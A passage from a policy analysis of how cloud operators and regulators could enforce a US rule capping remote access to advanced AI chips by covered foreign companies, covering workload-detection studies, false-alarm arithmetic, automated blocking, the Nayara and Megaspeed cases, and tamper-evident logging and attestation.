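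The method is less suited to enforcing the remote access rule than to identifying the very large training runs that Heim and colleagues had in mind. A customer with 50,000 connected chips is quite likely to be training something, but one with 800 H100s could plausibly be training a model, serving one to the public, or both. The operator therefore has to rely on subtler signals for the smaller customer.

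### What experiments found in 2026

Those signals come from the way training works. In each step, the chip runs data through the model, works backwards to calculate how the model should change, and then updates it. Serving only involves running data through the model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward calculation takes about twice as much computing as the forward one, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as serving to process the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari looked for such differences in nine of the chip's built-in readings, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfer.

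Other researchers measured a chip's electrical current from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They found the final update especially recognisable, because the chip is then mostly moving data in memory and its power briefly dips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but trained the detector only on the work a customer had declared, so that it would flag anything else.

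When many chips train one model together, they repeatedly stop calculating to exchange results. This can make the whole building's power use rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program designed to find this rhythm even when its speed drifts.

| Study | Data | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
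|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight chips together | 98.2% correct, with 3.06% of other work wrongly labelled as training | Detected 43–87% of the time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings from one chip | 97% correct on models the classifier had not seen | Detected 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
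| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Still at least 99.9% with five disguises, but much worse with corrupt reference data |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data for a whole data centre | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | Missed in up to 73% of five-minute observations |

These results are better than sceptics might have expected. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, or systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Each of the four studies appeared in the following seven months and addressed at least one of those gaps.

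Gargiulo and Kulp found training hardest to detect when the chip's operator updated only a small add-on to the model, which shortens the tell-tale dip, and hid these updates among long stretches of ordinary serving. Rahman and Tajdari had the most trouble detecting similar disguises by an evader who had studied an earlier version of their classifier. But their classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training spread over several chips, which they attribute partly to the communication between chips.

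Disguising training also slows it down or requires more computing. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A developer trying to defeat the building-level detector had to vary the work in each step so much that, in small-scale tests, it needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. At least 87% of such runs would still be caught within a day, according to Kimpson and colleagues.

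A covered company below the legal threshold has no reason to accept these drawbacks, because the rule doesn't restrict what it trains. It would have a reason if it claimed the recommender exemption, or if a government introduced quotas that counted only training.

### From the laboratory to a data centre

None of the experiments took place at the scale of the remote access rule, which allows up to 757 H100s without a licence. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and so did Kimpson, whose test model had only 168 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The H200 they used was a plug-in card with its own power cable. Many large clusters use chips mounted together on a board, which may require a different sensor.

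The building-level results come entirely from simulations, in which Kimpson and colleagues gave one job 90% of the data centre's computing power. That is realistic for a building with a single large tenant. In a public cloud where a covered company holds 700 of 20,000 chips, the rhythm of the company's job would be much fainter, and the operator would probably do better to measure power at each rack. Their program detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle could trigger it.

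False alarms would also add up quickly across many chips. Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only if at least three of five consecutive readings looked wrong, and it produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 700 chips would produce about 1,900 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is too little data for a reliable rate. An operator could wait to act until many chips raised alarms together, but it would first have to test that rule on real customers' work.

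### Could usage data confirm the recommender exemption?

The exemption covers only systems that recommend content, not those that generate it, so an operator cannot determine whether a system qualifies just by distinguishing training from serving. Recommenders also have to be trained, so signs of training would not prove that a customer had broken the conditions. Serving a chatbot would break them even without any training.

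An operator would instead have to distinguish a recommender from a generative model. Rahman and Tajdari tested language models, image classifiers, speech recognition and image generation, but do not name a recommender among their examples. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded language models and non-AI programs. Their accuracy figures are therefore of little use in judging how well an operator could apply this exemption. The task may also be getting harder, since some newer recommenders use the same basic design as language models.

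Kimpson's method is more promising because it checks whether a chip is doing its declared work, without needing examples of every forbidden use. An operator could record the power readings of a shopping company's recommender system during an inspection and later look for readings that differ. The readings might change if the company began using a language model on the same chips to write product descriptions.

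The method depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left a legitimate activity out of the reference data, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly during that activity, so the mistake was obvious. Corrupt data was more dangerous. Adding just 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no extra alarms that might have revealed the problem. A company that wanted to hide a chatbot could similarly run it while the operator was recording.

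Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work it should flag. For the exemption, the operator could run a small language model on some of the customer's chips and check whether the monitor flags it. This test would catch some faulty monitors, but not all. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor that missed the hidden training still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

Recommenders also change often, because companies update their models and shoppers behave differently during a sale. The operator would have to make new recordings after each major change, and the customer would have a new chance to corrupt them each time. Usage data could therefore give an operator a reason to question a customer, but it could not confirm an exemption by itself.

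### Adding up linked sites

For linked data centres, the operator needs one running total across all its sites, which is mainly a matter of record-keeping. Each site has to use the same identifier for the customer's corporate group, the same TPP figure for each type of chip and synchronised clocks. If staff in Osaka listed a tenant under the name of its Singapore subsidiary and staff in Tokyo listed it under the name of its Shanghai parent, the software might count it as two smaller customers.

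Moving a job between sites can briefly put a company over the threshold. Suppose a covered company holds 400 H100s in Osaka and wants to move to Tokyo. To avoid an interruption, the operator would normally start 400 chips in Tokyo before releasing the 400 in Osaka. For perhaps an hour, the company would hold 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP, and exceed the threshold though it only wanted 400. Moving the job in smaller groups, or keeping some of the allowance free for such moves, would be easier for the operator than explaining the excess to BIS afterwards.

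An operator may also be unable to see all the computing at a site. If it leases half the building to another cloud company, its records might show only that company's name and power use. The operator would have to ask this tenant how many of its chips serve covered companies.

### Customers with several providers

No operator can see what its customers rent from competitors. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, each operator sees about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. In total, the company rents 2,100 chips, or about 33.2 million TPP, which could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a year. Ansari identifies the inability to combine records from different providers as the main limitation of billing data.

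The company could use the chips for three separate models, but it might also be able to train one model across all three sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes this as a way to evade limits on computing, and notes that newer training methods make it easier because the sites need to communicate less often. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Operators could look for regular data transfers to other clouds, but each would see only its own end of the connection, and the customer could change the timing.

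It is unclear whether this would make the sites "linked" under the rule. They would share a workload, which fits National Law Review's description of linked data centres, but the customer would have connected them, possibly without the operators' knowledge. If BIS wants such arrangements to count, it should say so and explain what operators have to look for.

A quota would have the same weakness unless providers shared their records. A company could use its whole allowance with one provider, then copy the partly trained model to another and continue training with a fresh allowance. Heim and colleagues recommend recording each customer's rate of computation as well as the total, so that a provider can recognise a customer that would break a limit by continuing at the same rate elsewhere.

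### The privacy cost of pooling records

A government or an independent body could collect figures from all providers and add them up. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power figures for whole buildings would help to find undeclared chips but would not show which companies were renting them.

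For that, the register would need each customer's corporate group and the number of chips it held. Even those two facts are commercially sensitive. A competitor who saw a company suddenly go from 100 chips to 2,000 could infer that it was about to train a new model, and might take a long decline as a sign that it was running out of money. Many cloud providers develop AI models themselves, so customers would have good reason to object if providers could see each other's records.

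More detailed data poses a greater risk to customers' confidentiality. Rahman and Tajdari call their once-a-second readings privacy-preserving because they do not include code, data or model weights, but Heim and colleagues warn that some technical records could still expose details of a customer's data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. An operator that installed very fast current sensors would have to protect the recordings almost as carefully as the customer's own files.

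A register could enforce a capacity limit without such recordings. Each provider could send a daily peak TPP figure for each corporate group, and the register could alert BIS or another authority only when a group's combined total passed the limit. Providers would not see each other's figures. The register's staff would still hold a record of who was renting chips and where, which would be an attractive target for hackers.

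Leaving out small customers would intrude less on privacy but create another gap. If providers reported only groups with more than 3 million TPP, a company could rent 189 H100s from each of ten providers without appearing in the register. It would hold 1,890 chips, or about 29.9 million TPP. Requiring reports on much smaller rentals could expose this, but the register would then include many companies that will never come near the limit.

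## When should a system block a customer automatically?

Once an operator has records of its customers and their chips, it has to decide which actions its software may take without human approval. It should require better evidence for actions that would do more damage if they were mistaken. Refusing an order for more chips leaves the customer's existing service unaffected, but stopping a running job can destroy weeks of work and interrupt a service that thousands of people use.

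### Five responses, from mild to severe

Operators can already do most of this. Heim and colleagues call cutting off an account "highly feasible" and say that providers widely do it, since they control both the hardware and the software that manages it. They also suggest milder measures, such as limiting a suspicious customer's chips during an investigation, much as a bank temporarily flags a transaction. For the remote access rule, an operator might arrange its options like this:

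| Response | Trigger | Speed | Harm if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new capacity | An order would exceed the threshold without a licence | Seconds, before the software assigns any chips | The customer waits or rents elsewhere |
| Cap capacity | The customer is close to the threshold, or its ownership record is out of date | Seconds to set, but it has no effect until the customer wants more chips | The customer cannot expand at busy times |
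| Hold the account for review | New evidence conflicts with the customer's record | Minutes to freeze orders and renewals, then days to investigate | Delayed projects, and possibly a missed renewal |
| Suspend running jobs | A compliance officer confirms that service is above the threshold without a licence | Hours or days, after notice | Lost work and an outage for the customer's own users |
| Close the account | Proven deception, or a law that bans serving the customer | Days or weeks, unless the law requires an immediate stop | Loss of data and business, which may be impossible to reverse |

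Heim and colleagues also mention slowing a customer's access. A slowed chip still counts in full towards this rule's threshold, so the operator has to take chips away instead.

### Refusing an order

Suppose Tenant B, the Singapore subsidiary with a Chinese parent, has 500 H100s and orders 300 more. The software reserves 300 chips so that nobody else can take them, then looks up B's record, which shows the Chinese parent, no licence and no exempt use. It then calculates what B would hold:

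(500 + 300) × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

This is above the 12,000,000 threshold. B would exceed it alone, so the result is the same whether the operator counts covered companies separately or together. The software refuses the order, releases the 300 chips and logs the facts it used. B's existing 500 chips keep running.

The operator should tell B which limit caused the refusal and what B can do about it. If the operator counts each company separately, B could place a smaller order. The operator could apply for a BIS licence to supply all 300. If the ownership record is out of date, B can send proof and ask for a correction.

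Refusing a customer is a good candidate for full automation. The operator needs only a count of chips and an ownership record to decide, and does not have to know what the customer is computing. If the record is wrong, the customer loses some time and the operator may lose a sale, but neither loses any work.

BIS already expects some chip buyers to prevent access in this way. Its January 2026 policy on exporting certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register, includes a condition that the recipient use rigorous KYC procedures to "screen and prevent unauthorized remote access". A recipient that discovered such access in a monthly report would be too late to prevent it.

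### Stopping a job that is already running

Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 1,000 H100s under the exemption for recommender systems, and its power readings start to look like those of a language model. The operator knows how many chips the company has but is guessing what they are being used for. If the operator guesses wrong and stops the job, the company loses its recommendations, perhaps during a sale.

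The operator may also be unable to stop the suspicious work without stopping other work. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that providers could not block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. An operator without that access would have to switch off whole machines, including any running the permitted recommender.

Some decisions to stop a service depend on documents instead of guesses. Software can warn the operator and the customer months before a licence expires or a takeover closes. It can do the same for the 17 February 2027 deadline, which applies to operators that were already above the threshold. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that earlier Commerce Department guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

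Some operators may reach the deadline with an application still pending. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period, and advises companies to assess possible service interruptions now. It also warns that existing contracts may not give operators the protection they need.

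An operator in this position can take back some chips instead of closing the account. If its only covered tenant has 1,000 H100s, taking back 243 would leave 757, just within the threshold. The tenant could choose which jobs to move or stop, and would have known the date for weeks. Software could carry out the reduction, but a lawyer should first confirm that BIS has not granted the licence and that the operator's reading of the rule is correct.

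### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

An operator might be tempted to let a usage detector suspend customers automatically. Suppose that 20 of its 10,000 accounts are breaking the rules, and that the detector catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Researchers have achieved roughly similar rates in the laboratory when nobody was trying to disguise the work. The results would be:

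- Correct alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alarms: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Share of alarms that are correct: 19 ÷ 219 ≈ 9%

About ten in eleven flagged customers are innocent. Honest customers outnumber violators by 499 to one, so a false-alarm rate of just 2% produces far more alarms than the violators do. If the operator suspended every flagged account, it would interrupt about 200 honest customers to stop 19 violators. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.19%.

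A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would flag about 18 of the 19 violators again and wrongly flag only four honest customers again. But two tests that rely on power readings will probably make the same mistakes, because a film studio whose work looks like training in one will look like it in the other. Reading the customer's contracts would be a better second test, though a person would have to do it.

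The detector is more useful among customers who have a reason to cheat. If 50 customers claimed the recommender exemption and five claims were false, a detector with these error rates would flag about five violators and one honest customer. That would justify inspecting all six quickly, but not blocking them before the inspection, because one of them has done nothing wrong.

An alarm of this kind can justify asking the customer questions and opening a review. It can also justify capping the customer at its current capacity for a few days, because most customers would hardly notice. The cap should expire unless a reviewer renews it, because 219 reviews at four hours each would take one person about 22 weeks, and an honest customer who is last in the queue should not have to wait that long to rent another chip.

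### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

An operator can be certain who its customer is and still be wrong, or at least open to challenge, about whether it must cut that customer off. Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, in July 2025 is a well-documented example. It involved office software rather than AI chips, but the decision was similar.

The Indian oil refiner Nayara has about 8% of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July as part of a package against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of Nayara (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (Profit, 2025) reported that employees lost Outlook and Teams, and that Nayara said it had received no notice and could not reach its own data.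 Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services at 10:00 on Wednesday, before the hearing. Rediff (2025) dates the suspension to that Monday, which would make it about two days long. It may have begun earlier, since Nayara had prepared a lawsuit by then. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about continuing the service, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

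Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that Nayara withdrew its petition. The court recorded that the immediate grievance was resolved and left the company free to return if the problem recurred. The case therefore seems to have ended without a ruling on whether Microsoft had been entitled, or obliged, to suspend the service, though Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favour.

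The damage is easy to exaggerate because Nayara also cut back its refinery's operations that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cutback to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Still, Microsoft cut off a large company's email and data over a legal question, then restored them within days although the sanctions were still in force.

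Better detection would not have helped Microsoft, because the dispute was over what the EU's sanctions on Nayara required, not whether Nayara was sanctioned. An operator applying the remote access rule could have the same problem with a customer who exceeds the threshold under one interpretation of the rule but not another. Automatic enforcement can't settle which interpretation is right and would only speed up a mistake, so a disputed interpretation should trigger nothing more severe than a refusal.

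### How long can the operator wait?

A violator can keep computing during a human review, but training a large model takes so long that one more day makes little difference. A cluster of 800 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 2.7 × 10^22 operations in a day, which is about 0.3% of a training run of 10^25 operations. A full week would be about 2%. A bank investigating a stolen card has much less time, because the thief can empty the account in minutes.

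Waiting does more harm if the customer is about to finish a forbidden training run or needs the chips for only a few hours. The operator could set a shorter deadline for reviewing such cases, but it would need strong evidence to identify them, and a power reading alone would not be enough.

A delay in counting chips is more serious. If the operator's meters update the total once an hour, a customer could exceed the threshold for most of an hour before the software detected it. The operator should check the total before it assigns any chips, and use the hourly figures to catch mistakes, such as an engineer assigning machines by hand during a repair. When the software detects an excess, it can block further orders at once and alert someone. Suspending the customer automatically would be rash, because the excess might last only while a job moves between sites.

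### What happens when the policy service fails

The decision point will sometimes be out of service, so the operator has to choose in advance how the system handles orders when that happens. If the system "fails open", it approves orders without checking them, and a customer who could cause a failure could get as many chips as it wanted. If it "fails closed", it refuses every order, so a software fault could stop the operator's whole business.

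During a system failure, the software could hold all new orders for advanced chips but let running jobs continue, because the operator approved them when the system was working. This prevents new violations without interrupting service for customers who have done nothing wrong.

Some customers use software that automatically rents more chips at busy times, and for them a hold on new orders can be as bad as an outage. The operator could approve a maximum in advance and count all of it towards the threshold. A covered company that normally uses 200 H100s but may need 400 would count as holding 400. It could then expand during a failure without further approval, but the operator would have less capacity to offer other covered companies.

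The meters can also fail. If a site stops sending data, the software should keep using the last known count and alert an engineer. If it treated the missing count as zero, the customers would appear to have returned all their chips, and the software might rent out the same allowance twice.

### Notice, saved work and appeals

Training programs usually save their progress at intervals, so a sudden stop loses only the work done since the last save. If B had been training on 500 chips for ten days without saving, it would lose 120,000 chip-hours of work, compared with at most 500 if it saved every hour. Where B runs its own software on whole servers, the operator probably can't save B's work, so B needs a warning before it is blocked.

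A warning also gives a dishonest customer time to copy a half-trained model to another provider. The operator could reduce this risk by letting the job save its progress to the operator's storage and blocking large outbound transfers until the review ends. But that would keep an honest customer from its own data, which was one of Nayara's main complaints. A reasonable compromise might be to block only the files from the disputed job and leave email, customer records and other work available.

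The person who reviews a case should be able to clear the customer as well as suspend it. Heim and colleagues recommend keeping verification separate from enforcement, partly because a violation may call for a response other than loss of access. For example, an analyst could establish the facts and a manager could decide on the response.

The customer also needs a way to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. If an order was refused, correcting the company's ownership record might settle the matter the same day. If a service was suspended, the operator could promise to answer within one or two working days and to restore the service if it misses that deadline, unless the law forbids restoring it. Without such a promise, the customer's only remedy may be to go to court, as it was for Nayara.

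The contract has to state from the start that the operator can suspend service, how much notice the customer will get, and what happens to the customer's data. An operator that wants long-term customers may also have to offer compensation for wrongful suspensions, which would give it a reason to check its evidence.

### Should anyone outside the data centre be able to shut a customer off?

So far, the operator has decided when to block a customer. Governments could go further and demand a remote shut-off, which would let an official or a company in another country stop service. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) make a good case for controlling access to chips through rental. A cloud provider can restrict or end access at any stage, whereas a government cannot change how a buyer uses a chip after it has been exported.

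Heim and Egan defend the targeted restrictions in their proposal for customer checks by arguing that providers can withdraw access quickly, so the US government could wait and add restrictions if a serious danger appeared. They also warn that overly broad restrictions could drive customers to less regulated providers.

But this may not reassure a company that builds its business on rented chips, which has to consider what would happen if relations between two governments got worse. Nayara, an Indian company, lost a US company's services because of European sanctions, and other companies could reasonably conclude that they should buy from a local supplier. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) similarly says that a bill requiring new mechanisms on the chips themselves could undermine global trust in American semiconductors.

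A government could also abuse a shut-off, for example by threatening a foreign company during a trade dispute or punishing a developer it disliked. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the concentration of power among the main risks of controlling AI through computing. Any mechanism that can stop thousands of chips is an attractive target for hackers, who could use it to blackmail an operator or disable its customers' services.

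Operators can already cut customers off, so supporters can reply that the danger exists anyway. But an operator has reason to be careful, because it loses revenue and may face a lawsuit when it suspends a paying customer. A foreign official would bear few of those costs and so would have less reason to be careful.

A stronger reply is to reserve remote shut-off for a few severe cases. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting computing-based controls to risks that justify acting in advance, excluding small-scale computing, and adding procedural safeguards to every control. Kim's proposal for the Korea Economic Institute of America also keeps its strictest controls for high-risk work.

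The remote access rule gives little reason to build a remote shut-off, because an operator can enforce a capacity threshold when it assigns the chips. There would be a stronger case for a shut-off if a customer had lied about its owners and was close to finishing a model for a military programme. Even then, the government could legally order the operator to have its staff cut off the customer, which would take hours instead of seconds but leave no remote switch for a hacker to find.

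If a government insisted on a direct switch, it could at least require more than one party to approve its use. Sastry and colleagues discuss such "multiparty control" as a way to prevent risky training runs, and it could also apply to a shut-off switch. For example, the switch might need approval from both a court and the operator, and might stop only one named customer at a time. A hacker who stole one party's credentials could not then trigger the switch, and an official could not shut down a whole data centre by mistake.

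## How could a regulator check controls that the operator runs?

An operator that enforces the remote access rule has to turn away customers willing to pay. Refusing Tenant B's order for another 300 H100s would cost the operator about $5.3 million a year in revenue, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. The same operator runs the meter that counts B's chips, writes the policy used to decide on the order and keeps the log of the decision. If it approves the order and alters the records, BIS may have little other evidence to check.

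Chip suppliers are supposed to check the operator's work, but they earn more when the operator expands. A regulator therefore needs evidence that neither the supplier nor the operator can easily change. The kind of evidence it needs depends on why the controls failed.

### Careless, wilfully blind and complicit operators

A careless operator wants to comply but makes mistakes. An engineer might assign machines by hand during a repair, or the software might count one corporate group as two customers. Because the operator doesn't falsify its records, routinely comparing the access log, the bills and the chip inventory should expose most of these errors.

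A wilfully blind operator may accurately log what customers enter in the ownership field but avoid finding out whether it is true. Wilful blindness is no defence under the EAR's definition of knowledge, but the regulator still has to show what the staff suspected. Technical safeguards do little here, because a log of unchecked answers would pass any integrity test. An auditor who reads the customer files and asks for the missing documents would do more.

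An operator that knowingly breaks the rule can enter false information, leave chips out of the inventory or keep a second set of records. The regulator then needs evidence that the operator doesn't control, such as the chip maker's sales records, the electricity supplier's meter readings and findings from surprise inspections.

Employees are another source of information for a regulator. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines BIS collected from their information. On a penalty of $140 million, the size of BIS's July 2025 settlement, that would be $14 million to $42 million. The Senate passed the bill and sent it to the House of Representatives.

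### The Megaspeed case

Investigators in several countries have spent more than a year trying to establish what Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia hardware, did with its chips. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays a New York Times account that Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Its head, Alice Huang, committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year. The nonprofit C4ADS later linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

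US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which would violate US export controls. The company also provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reported. Serving these customers doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, and whether it could legally serve them was in dispute until November 2026.

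The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police visited the company to check what had happened to the chips. They also interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Nvidia had made its own checks. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion". A year later, he testified under oath that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He had also claimed that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips.

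Jensen Huang's testimony on 3 December 2026 made that count look less complete. He said that computers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he conceded smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. He also acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang that he had not reported to Nvidia's board. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The accusation is not a finding, but the relationship is another reason not to leave checks on an operator to its supplier.

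There is also inconclusive evidence about where the hardware went. In early 2026, Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found apparently unused server racks with no GPUs. An anonymous government official alleged that much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). In November, Bloomberg found loan documents that placed a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which require a US licence to ship to China, in a Shanghai data centre with reported ties to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* notes that it is unclear how the rack got there.

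Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls. In mid-November, NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reported that there had been no public finding of a violation, and Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reported that the authorities had disclosed no charges. The Commerce Department still put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, along with six companies that an official described as linked to it, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the six is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous". The Justice Department was still investigating in December.

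### What access logs could have shown

With accurate access logs from Megaspeed's remote service, BIS could have seen which Chinese companies had accounts, how many chips each held and for how long. It could then have worked out whether any of them used more than half of a data centre, the test that BIS now says applied at the time.

The same logs would have been much weaker evidence about smuggling. A chip in an unopened box never runs a job, so an access log can't show whether it is in storage or has been smuggled to China. BIS could still have compared the log with sales records. If an operator had bought 20,000 chips and only 12,000 had ever appeared in its log, BIS would have needed an explanation for the other 8,000. The operator might truthfully say they were in storage, but someone would have to open the boxes to confirm that the chips were there.

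Megaspeed would also have kept these logs itself, so investigators who received them in 2025 would have wanted to know whether anyone had edited the 2024 entries.

### Logs that expose later changes

Engineers can make a log "append-only", so that its software adds entries but never changes or deletes them. An operator with full control of the machine could get around this, so the log also needs a hash chain, a cryptographic method that makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint. In a hash chain, each new hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

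New hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

A toy version shows how this works. Start from zero. For each entry, multiply the previous hash by seven, add the number of chips that B holds, and keep the last three digits. Suppose B holds 500 chips, then 800 for an afternoon, which puts it above the legal threshold, then 500 again. The operator later changes the 800 to 700, which would have been within the limit:

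| Entry | Original log | Hash | Altered log | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 chips | 500 | 500 chips | 500 |
| 2 | 800 chips | 300 | 700 chips | 200 |
| 3 | 500 chips | 600 | 500 chips | 900 |

The third entry is the same in both logs, but its hash has changed from 600 to 900. Anyone who kept the original final hash can tell that the operator altered an earlier entry. A cheat could easily adjust another entry in this toy version to bring the final hash back to 600, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

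The chain works only if someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest hash. Otherwise the operator could change an entry, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent new log. To prevent this, the operator could send the latest hash to the regulator every hour. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a year of hourly deposits would come to about 280 kilobytes, and the regulator would not see the log entries. The operator could still rewrite entries made since the last deposit without being detected, but not older ones.

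The operator should also sign each hash with a private cryptographic key. It could not then plausibly deny sending the hash, and two different signed hashes for the same point in the log would be strong evidence that it was keeping two versions of the log.

If the operator falsely records on the first day that B's parent is Japanese, the chain will preserve the lie. It also cannot reveal events that the operator never recorded. But it forces a dishonest operator to lie at the time, before it knows what investigators will ask, and then to keep its bills, contracts and emails consistent with the lie for years. A careless operator will rarely manage that, and even a complicit one may find it difficult.

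### Attesting the policy software

The regulator may also want to check that the operator is running the policy it submitted for review. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware or software about its identity or state, can help. When a server starts, a security chip can calculate the hash of each piece of software as it loads. The regulator sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, using a key the operator cannot read. The random number stops the operator from sending an old report. The regulator then compares the hashes with those of the version it reviewed.

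The hashes have to cover the settings as well as the program. Otherwise, an operator could run the approved software but set it to count each covered company separately instead of all of them together, which would change the result for Tenants B and C.

An engineer might still assign chips without using the approved software. To prevent this, servers could require an approval signed by the decision point before starting a customer's job, but then the regulator would need attestation from those servers too. Attestation tools for chips don't provide this. NVIDIA (2026) describes checks that cover the integrity of its GPUs' firmware but not an operator's access policy.

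Security updates are also a problem, because each one changes the hash. If a reviewer took three weeks to approve each new version, operators would have to either run vulnerable software or fail attestation. The regulator could accept updates provisionally and review them afterwards, but an altered policy could then go undetected for a short period.

### Comparing records with power and chip inventories

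A regulator can check an operator's totals against figures from other companies. The chip maker knows how many chips it sold, and the electricity supplier knows how much power the building used. Many operators rent their buildings, so the landlord also has figures. DayOne, one of Megaspeed's landlords, had rented 18 megawatts to a Megaspeed unit, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*.

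A regulator could compare the chip use a tenant reports with the power the landlord's meter records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so 18,000 busy H100s would need about 18 megawatts. If a tenant reported that many but the meter rarely passed 6 megawatts, many of the chips would have to be idle, in boxes or elsewhere. If the meter showed more power than the reported chips need, the cause might be undeclared machines or just inefficient cooling.

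These comparisons are good at finding missing or undeclared chips, but they can't reveal that the operator has recorded B's 500 chips under Tenant A's name, because the building uses the same power and contains the same chips either way. Somebody has to look at the contracts and payments to find that.

They also depend on knowing which buildings to look at. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. The 758 H100s that would exceed the remote access threshold need only about 0.76 megawatts by the same conversion, so a complicit operator could probably hide a second cluster of that size from satellites. Sales records are a better starting point but are incomplete. In Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner.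 They attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming the companies.

### Audits and inspections

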